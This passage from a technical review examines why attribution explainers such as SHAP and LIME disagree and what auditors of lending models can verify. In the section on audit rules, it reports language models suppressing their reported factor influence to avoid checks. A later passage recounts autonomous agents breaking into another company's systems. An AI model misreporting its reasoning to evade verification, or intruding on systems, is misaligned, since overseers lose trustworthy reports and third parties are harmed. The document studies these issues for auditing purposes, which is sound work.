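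LIME can report either kind of quantity, depending on a software setting. Patel (2026) explains in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that, by default, LIME sorts each continuous feature in tabular data into quartiles and scores membership of a quartile. With this sorting turned off, LIME returns a slope per standard deviation of the feature, while SHAP values for the same model are in units of probability.

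The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against. The interviewee would trust the prediction only if bankruptcy counted towards refusal. But suppose that each past bankruptcy adds 0.1 to the model's probability of refusal, and the applicant has had one. Bankruptcy then gets an attribution of +0.1 against a baseline of people with no bankruptcies, and −0.05 against a baseline of previously refused applicants who average 1.5. Both attributions describe the same model, in which bankruptcy raises the probability of refusal.

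### Interactions and correlated features

Explainers can disagree even when they all report amounts and draw on the same data for the baseline. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace such disagreements to two sources: how a method divides up interactions and how it handles correlated features. Their example is the function

f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₁ averages zero, and x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The value of x₄ is normally distributed around x₃ with a variance of 1, and the other features are independent.

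When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the credit x₁ gets for the term 3x₁x₂ depends on whether x₁ switches from its baseline to its actual value before or after x₂ does. If x₁ switches first, the term still averages zero, so x₁ gets no credit. If x₁ switches last, the term's average rises from 0 to 3, so x₁ gets 3. SHAP averages over all orders, so x₁ gets 1.5. All three conventions appear in commonly used explainers.

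Herbinger and colleagues prove a general version. If two methods handle missing features in the same way, their attributions for feature i differ by

φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ w(S) × Δ(S)

where the sum runs over every set S that contains i and at least one other feature. Δ(S) is the part of the effect that comes from all the features in S acting together, beyond what smaller sets account for, and the weights w(S) depend on the two methods. In the example, Δ for x₁ and x₂ is 3. Its weight is 1 when comparing "switch last" with "switch first", and 1/2 when comparing SHAP with "switch first". Without interactions, every Δ(S) is zero and the methods agree.

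In the marginal version, learning that x₄ = 1 adds 2 to the expected output. In the conditional version, it also makes x₃ = 1 more likely, because the two features are correlated. This raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to about 0.76, so x₄ gets about 2.76 if it switches first. This is the same effect as in the two-district town.

Herbinger and colleagues propose GRANITE, a method that uses a decision tree to split the data into regions where explainers agree better. In the region where x₂ = 1, for example, the interaction term is 3x₁, and all three conventions give x₁ the same value, 3. Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. Whether a day was a working day mattered only through interactions, because rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. With a tree three levels deep, which allows at most eight regions,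 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model and the type of disagreement. Effects that vary smoothly may need many more regions.

The agreement can hide a feature's effect from auditors. Within the region x₂ = 1, x₂ never varies, so every method assigns it an attribution of zero. If x₂ recorded a person's sex, all the explainers would give sex zero attribution in both regions, even though changing it would change this person's output by 6. An auditor who uses GRANITE therefore has to read the splits as part of the explanation.

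### Sampling noise

Some differences are estimation error. Patel measured this by running KernelSHAP and LIME repeatedly on the same 120 people and the same random forest, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Krishna and colleagues ran their explainers until the results settled or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so estimation error is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found.

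However, repeat runs do not reveal an error that is the same every time. Such an error may have caused the gap between two estimates of Shapley values for the language model with a planted trigger word.

Patel's main experiment also shows that a rank correlation can miss changes in the size of an attribution. Before passing each person's age to the model, Patel replaced it with the midpoint of one of three equally wide bands. The feature rankings barely moved, with a median rank correlation of 0.979 for KernelSHAP. But in 94% of cases, the predicted class stayed the same while age's SHAP value changed by more than nearly all the differences between repeat runs. The median change was about 5% of the total attribution. Patel proves that the rounding is equivalent to explaining the same model for a person of the rounded age, against a baseline of rounded ages, so KernelSHAP was not at fault.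 An auditor who wants to know how much age counted, and not just where it ranked, would need to know about the rounding.

### Different models with the same predictions

Attributions can also differ when the explainer stays the same and the models make the same predictions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP attributions on test cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

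Thackshanaramana explains the gap by interactions between features. A tree can learn that education matters more for people with long experience, so its SHAP value for education also depends on experience, whereas in a linear model it depends only on education.

The evidence that model type is the main cause of the disagreement is weaker than the paper suggests. As a control, Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, with different random seeds and got a rank correlation of exactly 1.000. XGBoost draws no random samples under its default settings, so the seeds probably had no effect. The study also computed SHAP values with one algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression, which may explain part of the gap. Pairs of neural networks averaged 0.552, barely above the 0.509 to 0.525 for pairs of different model types.

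The practical consequences are clearest in census data on income. When XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction about a person, XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana warns that a fairness audit would flag sex for logistic regression but not for XGBoost.

Attributions may be right to differ between two models that make the same prediction, because "the same prediction" here means only that both models put a person on the same side of the cut-off. Two lenders can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and changing the entry for sex might then reverse one refusal but not the other. However, the result rules out using one model's attributions to explain another, for example when a developer explains a deployed system with attributions from a simple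 stand-in.

For similar reasons, an auditor should be careful with the reliability score that Thackshanaramana proposes, which averages the rank correlations between several models that make the same prediction. When the score exceeded 0.7, a further model agreed with the explanation 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana recommends sending low-scoring cases to human review instead of giving one model's explanation as the official reason. But the score measures how typical an explanation is, not how accurate it is for the deployed model. If the deployed model relied on sex and the alternatives did not, that reliance could lower the score, even though an auditor would need to report it.

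### From disagreement to "one of them is wrong"

Sarpong and Commey argue that methods that compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. Before reporting a disagreement, they recommend that the auditor check that both methods explain the same output (not a probability in one case and its logarithm in the other) and use the same units, such as whole words. Both methods should also use the same baseline and treat missing features in the same way, and the auditor should estimate each result's error by comparing it with a longer run. The gradient and KernelSHAP fail this check. Two estimates of the same SHAP value can pass it, and if they still differ by more than their estimated errors, at least one is wrong.

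Sarpong and Commey go further and say that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model", which seems too strong. In the example from *GRANITE*, the disagreement about x₁ is proportional to the coefficient of x₁x₂, which is 3, and would vanish without that term. The disagreement reflects both the choices and the model, so someone who knows the choices can learn something about the model from it.

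If SHAP and Integrated Gradients use the same baseline on a smooth enough model and differ by more than numerical error, the auditor can conclude that the model contains an interaction between features, meaning that it is not a sum of one-feature functions. The two methods always agree on such sums. The difference does not show which inputs the interaction affects. Nor does agreement rule out an interaction, since the two methods also agreed on the lending models a + b − ab and ab, which both contain one.

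Two compatible attributions can still lead to contradictory advice. If an adviser reads a positive SHAP value as "earn more" and a negative gradient as "earn less", at least one recommendation is wrong for that applicant. The adviser can find out which by running the model with a different income, but not by comparing the methods' reputations.

### From agreement to "both are right"

In the counterexample in Theorem 3.4 of Bilodeau and colleagues, every complete and linear method gives the feature the same score, whatever the model does near the input. Agreement between such methods is therefore not independent confirmation. An auditor who has used SHAP gains no protection against this problem by adding Integrated Gradients or any other method with the same two properties.

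Trying several baselines may not help either. In the earlier example of a lender that uses only income, the rising and falling models with c = −3.125 both gave income an attribution of +1. If the baseline is a single person with an income of −1 instead of the whole spread of incomes, the attribution is +3.5 for the rising model and +1.5 for the falling one. With a single person at +1, the two values swap. An auditor who ran SHAP and Integrated Gradients with all three baselines would get six positive attributions for each model, and for the falling model all six would suggest the wrong direction for income's effect.

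Agreement between explainers is evidence for a claim only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. LIME and KernelSHAP hide the same image regions, so if a network reacts oddly to hidden regions, both explanations are likely to be affected. In the study of hospital tags on X-rays, several explainers highlighted tags that the network ignored. An auditor who counted how many explainers agreed would have become more confident in the false conclusion that the network used the tags.

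Adding the gradient can help with sufficiently small changes, but then the evidence comes from the gradient. Its agreement with SHAP adds nothing unless the auditor knows more about the model.

### An explanation needs a question

If explainers measure different things, someone has to specify what each one measures. Bordt and colleagues define a statistic of a function as any rule that takes a function, a distribution of inputs and one particular input, and returns a list of numbers. SHAP, LIME and the gradient fit this definition, as do a model's error rate and measures of its fairness. They argue that a statistic has an interpretation only if it makes some intuitive idea precise and the link between the two is clear.

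One way to establish such a link is to show that different formalisations of the idea are equivalent. In the 1930s, logicians proposed several definitions of a computable function, which all turned out to be equivalent. Attribution methods are meant to identify which features are "important", but they produce different results. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea. Finding that two explainers agree on one loan application is also much weaker than proving that two definitions are equivalent in every case.

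Another way to choose between explainers is to list the properties that any good answer must have and show that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP this way, and a participant in the study by Krishna and colleagues preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad partly because of its axioms. How strongly such an argument supports a method depends on how relevant the properties are to the question being asked.

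Disagreement alone does not discredit a statistic. The mean and median income of a town differ when a few residents are very rich, and economists use both because they know what each one measures. Bordt and colleagues use this comparison to argue against expecting benchmarks to supply an interpretation. They suggest that collecting some distributions and testing whether the mean or the median explains them better would be absurd. The gradient likewise has a clear meaning, even when other explainers give different results.

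People can misread a statistic even when its meaning is clear. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, yet people often take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues expect more such errors with attributions, which are more complicated and often have no agreed meaning. One of their examples is treating a zero attribution for a protected characteristic as proof that a model is fair.

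They recommend starting from a specific question and using an existing statistic if one answers it. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender approves men and women at the same rate should compare the two rates rather than check whether sex has a SHAP value of zero.

For the applicant with both a guarantor and collateral, "no effect" and "half the credit" were correct answers to different questions about the guarantor. If an auditor reports only that the guarantor was "important", readers can't tell which question was answered, and a developer could exploit that ambiguity by choosing whichever explainer produces the more convenient list.

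## Whether an auditor can check an explanation supplied by the developer

Often the developer, or the company using the model, computes the explanation and gives the auditor only the result. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, but Günther and colleagues point out that such a right means little if a developer can make the explanation up. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the explanation describes the model at all.

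### A choice of defensible explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. A team debugging its own model is in a cooperative context, since everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. The context is adversarial when a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who might sue, because the bank would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest. They argue that explanations computed after the decision fail in adversarial contexts, even if the bank follows a published method exactly.

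Bordt and colleagues base their argument on how many choices the published methods leave to the bank. The bank chooses the explainer, its settings, the baseline data and which of several equally accurate models to deploy. On the German loan data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person under a single model, so the bank could pick the one that suited it. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

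The choice of baseline, the group an applicant is compared with, can alone determine whether a sensitive feature shows up in an explanation. Suppose a lender's model deducts 2 points from every woman's score. If the baseline is all past applicants, half of them men, SHAP gives a refused woman −1 for sex. If the baseline is only women, it gives her exactly 0, because everyone in the baseline gets the same deduction. The lender could defend the second baseline as comparing like with like, and the auditor couldn't object that the lender miscalculated, because both numbers are correct SHAP values. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations.

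A regulator could remove much of this discretion by prescribing the explainer, settings and baseline before the lender sees any results, even if the prescribed method is not uniquely correct. But the lender would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can have different SHAP values even where their predictions match. An examiner would struggle to argue that the lender should have deployed a different one.

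### Comparing explanations with decisions

Outsiders might still detect explanations that are unrelated to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who collects many decisions with their explanations and checks whether they are consistent with one another.

A local explanation of the decision at x can be defined as a region Rₓ that contains x and a simple rule gₓ that should reproduce the model's decisions within that region. For example, a lender might state that it refuses applicants with incomes below 30,000 and debts above 10,000. This is an anchor, which gives a box-shaped region and a single decision for everyone in it. Gradient explanations and LIME fit the definition less neatly because they imply a linear rule in some ball around x but usually don't give its size.

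The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the rule and the model f disagree:

L(x) = P( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in Rₓ )

The auditor chooses the largest tolerable local loss, γ. The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose explanations reach or exceed it:

L_γ = P( L(x) ≥ γ )

If γ is 0.1 and L_γ is 0.3, then 30% of people received an explanation that is wrong for at least 10% of the cases it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer L_γ to the average local loss because the average can be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre.

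The key quantity is locality, λ, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. If the smallest region contains one applicant in 1,000, λ is 0.001.

The auditor sees n cases drawn at random from the population, with the model's decision and the explanation for each. The auditor has to estimate L_γ from these, with a relative tolerance ε₁ for the threshold γ and a tolerance ε₂ for the estimated share. The auditor cannot choose the cases or look inside the model.

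### How much data the check needs

An auditor can only judge an explanation by looking at other cases in its region, and small regions rarely contain any. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing procedure and almost every data distribution, there are a model and an explainer with locality λ on which the procedure fails at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

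Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances, the amount of data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/λ, even if every explanation is an anchor.

The exponent is slightly below 1 because the auditor can pool evidence from many regions. To limit the benefit of pooling, the proof constructs models for which the auditor learns nothing useful from fewer than about m = 1/ε cases in a region. A sample of n cases contains roughly n(nλ)^m groups of m cases that share a region with the case being explained. These groups start to appear when n reaches about λ^(−m/(m+1)), which approaches 1/λ as m grows.

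A matching upper bound shows that large regions make the check feasible. The auditor splits the sample in two and tests the explanations in one part against the decisions in the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this requires

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

If every region covers at least 5% of the data, γ and ε₁ are 0.1, and ε₂ is 0.05, the formula gives about 200,000 cases. A regulator with access to a large lender's records might have that many, but a group of rejected applicants would not.

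### Three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how small the regions can get with an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the other two are slightly smaller and slightly larger. A case is equally likely to lie on any of the three. The model outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two.

Suppose a point on the outer sphere is explained by a ball around it and a linear rule. If the ball is wide, the spheres curve too much inside it for a linear rule to separate the −1 cases from the +1 cases. A linear rule can work in a ball narrow enough that the spheres are almost flat inside it, but such a ball contains very little data. By the theorem, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. The exponent is 1 − d because a sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so a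 patch one third as wide has roughly 3^(1−d) times the area.

The limit is one case in nine in three dimensions and 3^(−19), or about one in 1.2 billion, in 20 dimensions. With a million random cases, an auditor would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding another case in that region. Credit models commonly use 20 features, but real applicants do not lie on spheres, so this figure is not an estimate for actual lenders.

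The model is simple, since its answer depends only on the distance from the centre. A rule stated in terms of that distance would cover the whole population, and an auditor could easily check it. The difficulty comes from requiring a linear explanation of a curved boundary.

### How far the result reaches

The audit needs so much data partly because it estimates L_γ rather than the average local loss, which would take less. If every region held the same share λ of the data, a sample of n cases would contain about n²λ pairs in which one case fell in the other's region. The error rate across those pairs estimates the average. With λ = 3^(−19), 340,000 cases would yield about 100 pairs. A low average also limits how many explanations can have a high local loss. If the average is 1%, at most 10% of explanations can have a local loss of 10% or more. But even estimating the average takes too much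 data when there are many dimensions. With 100 dimensions and λ = 3^(−99), it would take more than 10²³ cases to yield even one such pair.

Locality is also a minimum over regions, so a single tiny region can make it tiny. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account that applies to anchors. They study how much data it takes to estimate the share of positive decisions in each case's region, allowing a small average squared error. For a known model, this depends on the size of the largest set of cases in which no case lies in another's region and each case's region contains a case with the opposite decision. A few rare cases with tiny regions therefore add little to the data needed, but many small, separate regions add a lot. Bressan and colleagues see this as further support for the negative result, because explanations of high-dimensional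 models tend to have many such regions.

The result for known models also implies that even an auditor who knows every decision the model would make may need a lot of data, because the share of positive decisions in a region depends on who is in it.

SHAP falls outside the framework because a SHAP explanation has neither a region nor a rule. This makes it harder to check. An attribution of +0.03 for income implies nothing definite about any other applicant, so no other decision can contradict it. An auditor who knows the average output on the baseline can check whether the attributions add up to the correct total, but many invented lists of attributions would also pass this check.

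Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing their check is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A region that contains only x always has zero loss, but the auditor learns nothing from it beyond the decision for x. An accurate rule can also cite a feature the model doesn't use. In the earlier two-district town, where district and ethnic group coincide, a model that reads only the district and one that reads only the group make the same decision about every resident, so the rule "district 1 is approved" passes the check for both.

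The bound assumes that the auditor receives sampled cases. An auditor who can choose the inputs can create as many cases in a region as they like, so a small λ is no longer an obstacle.

### When the explanations are truthful

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the developer's explanations and test the decisions directly. However, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) find in *XAudit* that truthful explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs.

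In one auditing framework, the auditor knows what type of model the developer uses, chooses each input, and receives the decision with an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether changing a given feature alone ever changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

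If a classifier is linear, an auditor can tell from one truthful counterfactual whether it uses a given feature. The shortest path from an input to the decision boundary runs parallel to the classifier's weight vector. If the nearest input with a different decision has 0.4 more income, 0.2 less debt and the same age, then the weight on age is zero, and age doesn't affect any decision.

Other explanations help less reliably. In the worst case, anchors save essentially no queries, because an accurate anchor can add no information beyond the decision itself. With more typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries to learn a linear classifier on census data. For decision trees, the explanation was the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. On a tree of depth 15 trained on credit data, finding that the model used sex as a feature took 54 queries on average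 with these paths and 905 with random testing. Every tree in this experiment used the feature being tested, but showing that a tree does not use a feature can take many more queries, because the auditor may have to explore the whole tree.

These savings depend on the developer's honesty. If the developer answers every query using a different model, the auditor cannot detect it, so Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check some of them. The auditor can confirm with one query that a counterfactual gets a different decision, but proving that no closer counterfactual exists can be computationally hard. For anchors, the auditor can sample cases from the stated region and count errors. Estimating the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 cases,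 however small the region is. Since this can take more queries than random testing, Yadav and colleagues recommend auditing without anchors when the developer is likely to lie.

### Proving that the calculation was correct

Cryptography can replace some of this trust without revealing the model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the bank publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. With each decision, the bank also supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The bank and the customer both contribute to the random numbers that LIME uses, so the bank cannot keep resampling until it likes the result.

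For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The system prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. It does not make LIME faithful or protect against manipulation in the model itself.

An auditor who has the network can check SHAP values as well. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes an interval guaranteed to contain the exact SHAP value for a given baseline. The algorithm divides the possible sets of features into groups, bounds the network's output on each group, and keeps splitting the groups until the interval is narrow enough. Any value the developer reports outside that interval is wrong.

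On the German loan data, the algorithm found exact values in a median of 20 seconds. On a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to determine the values to within 10% of the network's output but could not reach 1% within ten minutes. It produced no tight bounds for three datasets with fewer features, so scale remains a serious limit. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies even to exact values, so an auditor cannot tell from them which way a change in income would move the score.

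### Checking more than the developer reports

An auditor with a limited budget may check only the features that the developer calls important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rewards under-reporting. The paper studies language models that report how much each factor, or part of a prompt, influenced their answer, but the same incentive applies to a developer. In the paper, a verifier replaces one factor several times, records how often the answer changes, and penalises the squared difference between that frequency and the reported influence.

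Suppose there are two factors, each of which changes the answer half the time, and the verifier makes one check consisting of three replacements. Even a truthful report incurs an expected penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.083, from sampling noise. If the verifier checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, a false report of zero importance for both factors is never checked and incurs no penalty.

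Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to the report. In this example, truthful reporting has a higher payoff than reporting nothing once more than a quarter of checks are reserved. With 30 replacements per check, there is less noise, and reserving just over 3% is enough. When Zhang and colleagues told five commercial language models the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between suppression and truthful reporting as the checking rule changed. An auditor checking attributions should therefore also test features at the bottom of the developer's list, because a developer who wanted to hide reliance on sex would rank that feature there.

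### The case for model access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only solution is to give auditors more access to the model. Developers resist this to protect trade secrets and private data, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they often grant outsiders only black-box access.

How much further access helps depends on the claim being audited. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to recognise when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They scored how well the detectors separated honest from false responses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only the model's yes-or-no decisions stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06,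 and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

More access reduced the error in estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs the auditor can already see. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimator was large enough to use them. The audited models were small classifiers with five inputs. The detectors learned from about 1,000 models with labelled examples of false responses, which a real auditor would rarely have.

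Goyal and colleagues also describe how restricted access can be after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

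Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with full access to the source code and training data could confirm that the developer had run an explainer properly, but would still have no standard for preferring its output to another explainer's. The examiner could, however, retrain the system, run new tests and choose the questions, given enough staff and computing power.

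## Which audit claims attributions can still support

Even with the right model, an agreed baseline and exact attributions, what an auditor should report depends mostly on what they know about the model from other sources. A hypothetical loan application shows why.

A lender's model scores applicants in points, and the lender approves those with 60 or more. One woman scores 52, so the lender refuses her. The baseline is last year's applicants, who averaged 81 points. These are her SHAP values:

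| Feature | Her value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | High | −20 |
| Income | 24,000 | −12 |
| Years at current address | 6 | +3 |
| Sex | Female | 0 |

At least two very different models could produce this list. In both, income and years at address each add their own points, whatever the other features are. In Model A, high debt also costs 40 points compared with low debt, and sex has no effect. In Model B, high debt costs 20 points on average, and the model then adjusts the score for the combination of debt and sex:

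| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −10 | +30 |
| Man | +10 | −30 |

Suppose all four combinations are equally common in the baseline and unrelated to the other features. If sex takes its actual value before debt does, the average adjustment rises from 0 to +10. If sex comes second, the adjustment falls from 0 (the average for people with high debt) to −10. The two changes cancel, so sex gets an attribution of 0, and debt gets −20 under both models. But under Model B, changing only the entry for sex would raise this woman's score to 72, and she would get the loan.

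### Claims that hold for both models

The safest claim is that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, which completeness guarantees. An auditor could write: "The applicant scored 29 points below last year's average. SHAP divides this difference into −20 for debt, −12 for income, +3 for years at current address and 0 for sex." This is true whatever the model does elsewhere, as long as the calculation is accurate and the report states the baseline.

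Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as the baseline. If an audit report omits these assumptions, a reader cannot tell what an attribution such as "−20 for debt" means.

A correct total is weak evidence that the individual attributions are right. KernelSHAP forces its attributions to sum to the total, so they would add up to −29 even if sampling error had distorted every one of them.

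The gradient supports a claim about the rate of change at one point, such as "At an income of 24,000, the score is rising by one point per 1,000 of additional income." The model must have a slope at that point, and the gradient does not show how far the rate continues. Such claims are usually uninformative for models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, because their output changes in steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

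### Linear and additive models

If the auditor knows that the score is linear in income and that income does not interact with other features, the attribution gives the direction and size of income's effect. Suppose the average income in the baseline is 36,000. The applicant earns 24,000, which is 12,000 less, and loses 12 points, so each 1,000 is worth one point. She needs 8 more points, which an income of 32,000 would give her.

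The auditor could then write: "This model's score changes linearly with income. With all other entries unchanged, an income of 32,000 would have given a score of 60." The auditor has to get the first claim from the model's code or documentation.

Additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, are nearly as safe. If two applicants x and y have the same baseline, the baseline average cancels when the auditor subtracts one attribution from the other:

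φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(y) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(yᵢ)

The difference is exactly what applicant y would gain or lose by having x's income. If someone earning 32,000 also has an income attribution of −12, raising the refused applicant's income to 32,000 would not change their score. A single list of attributions gives only one point on the curve, but with attributions for enough applicants, the auditor can plot the whole curve up to a constant.

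The same data can show that a model is not additive. In an additive model, everyone with the same value for a feature gets the same attribution for it. Under Model B, women with high debt get 0 for sex, but women with low debt get +20, so the model must contain an interaction.

Conversely, if every feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own value for all possible inputs, the model is additive, because completeness makes its output the baseline average plus a sum of one-feature functions. An auditor who checks a sample of applicants can confirm the condition only for the combinations of feature values in that sample, so the model's specification remains better evidence of additivity.

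To keep the guarantees of the linear case, the auditor also has to explain an output in which the model is linear. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, is linear in the logarithm of the odds of repayment (the log-odds) but not in the probability. One more year at an address adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, but it adds more to a probability near 50% than to one near 95%. Attributions of the probability therefore lose those guarantees.

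### Comparing attributions between groups

Auditors often want to make a claim about a group rather than one applicant. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State et al., 2023) proves that if a protected characteristic varies and its attribution is zero for everyone in the data, the output of a linear model with independent features is unrelated to that characteristic.

When features depend on one another, a zero attribution for the protected group variable does not show that a model treats the groups equally. In one counterexample, a feature x₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected group is defined by x₁², which is 1 or 4. If the score is x₁, both marginal and conditional SHAP give the group variable an attribution of zero for everyone. But a lender that approves scores above 1.5 would approve half of the group with x₁² = 4 and nobody in the group with x₁² = 1.

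Mougan and colleagues therefore compare the attributions of all features between groups. They train a second classifier, the "inspector", to guess a person's group from that person's attributions, and test it on new data. They score it by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If the attributions are unrelated to group membership, the AUC is 1/2 for every inspector. A value clearly above 1/2 on the test data is evidence that the attributions differ between groups.

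By completeness, the output is the sum of the attributions plus a constant, so if the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, the outputs do too. The reverse does not hold, because differences in attributions can cancel in the sum. Suppose a score adds points for income and savings, and one group typically has high income and low savings while the other has the opposite. The two groups' scores can have the same distribution even though their attributions are quite different.

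*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* claims too much when it concludes that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently". In the income and savings example, the model applies the same formula to everyone, and the attributions differ because the applicants do. A lender that used only income would fail the test wherever men and women have different incomes. Whether that counts as unequal treatment is a legal and moral question that an auditor cannot settle with the AUC.

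An AUC of 1/2 does not clear the model either, because the inspector may be too simple. In the counterexample with x₁, a linear inspector scores exactly 1/2 because group 4 has both the highest and the lowest attributions. An inspector that uses the absolute value of x₁'s attribution separates the groups perfectly.

The audit has another gap if the model receives sex as an input. Mougan and colleagues exclude the protected feature from the inspector's inputs, so a model that deducted 2 points from every woman's score could pass as long as its other inputs were unrelated to sex.

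The theory also assumes exact Shapley values. An auditor who has met these conditions could write: "In this sample, attributions for income and savings differ between men and women by more than chance would explain."

### Attributions as leads

An auditor can also use an attribution to decide what to test, even if the attribution is wrong. Under Model B, the +20 for sex among women with low debt would be a good reason to change the entry for sex and run the model again. The auditor can then report: "Attributions for sex varied between applicants of the same sex. We changed this entry for the refused applicant, and her score rose from 52 to 72." The finding is in the second sentence, which would be true even if the attributions had been badly estimated.

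The refused woman's attribution for sex was zero, which would not have given auditors a reason to test that feature. Auditors therefore have to test the features that matter most to the audit, whatever their attributions.

### Four sentences in a loan report

A draft report on the refused applicant might contain the following sentences, none of which follows from her attributions.

| Draft sentence | What her attributions show | What would justify the sentence |
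|---|---|---|
| "Staying longer at her address would raise her score." | Six years earn 3 points more than the baseline average for this feature | The curve for this feature in an additive model, or a run with more years |
| "The decision does not depend on her sex." | The effects of sex average zero over the orders in which features can switch | A run with only the entry for sex changed |
| "The model does not discriminate by sex." | Nothing about other applicants, or about features that stand in for sex | A definition of discrimination and tests that match it |
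| "The lender refused her because of her debt." | Debt has the largest share of her distance from the average | A definition of "because" and a comparison with the cut-off |

Bilodeau and colleagues rule out the inferences in the first two sentences for complete and linear methods. If the model were known to be additive, the second inference would be valid, because a correct zero for a yes-or-no feature that varies in the baseline would then mean that the feature has no effect. The first would still be invalid, because points for years at address could peak at six years and then fall, and the attribution could still be +3.

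A fact about the entry for sex is not enough to support the third sentence. Even if changing that entry never changed a decision, the model could use a feature closely related to sex, just as a lender could use district in place of ethnic group.

The fourth sentence is doubtful even under Model A, where the attributions are as informative as they can be. They divide up the 29-point gap between this applicant's score and the average, but the lender refused her because she was 8 points short of the cut-off. She would have scored 72 if her debt had contributed the average number of points, or 64 if her income had. Either score would have been enough, so calling debt "the reason" leaves out information she could have used. An auditor could instead write: "Debt accounts for the largest part of the gap between her score and the average. Either low debt or an income of 32,000 would have brought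 her to the cut-off, with the other entries unchanged." Her attributions support the first sentence, but the auditor would need to know the model or test it directly to support the second.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Some laws require lenders to explain decisions like this one. An attribution that cannot support an audit finding may still satisfy such a law, depending on what the explanation must include.

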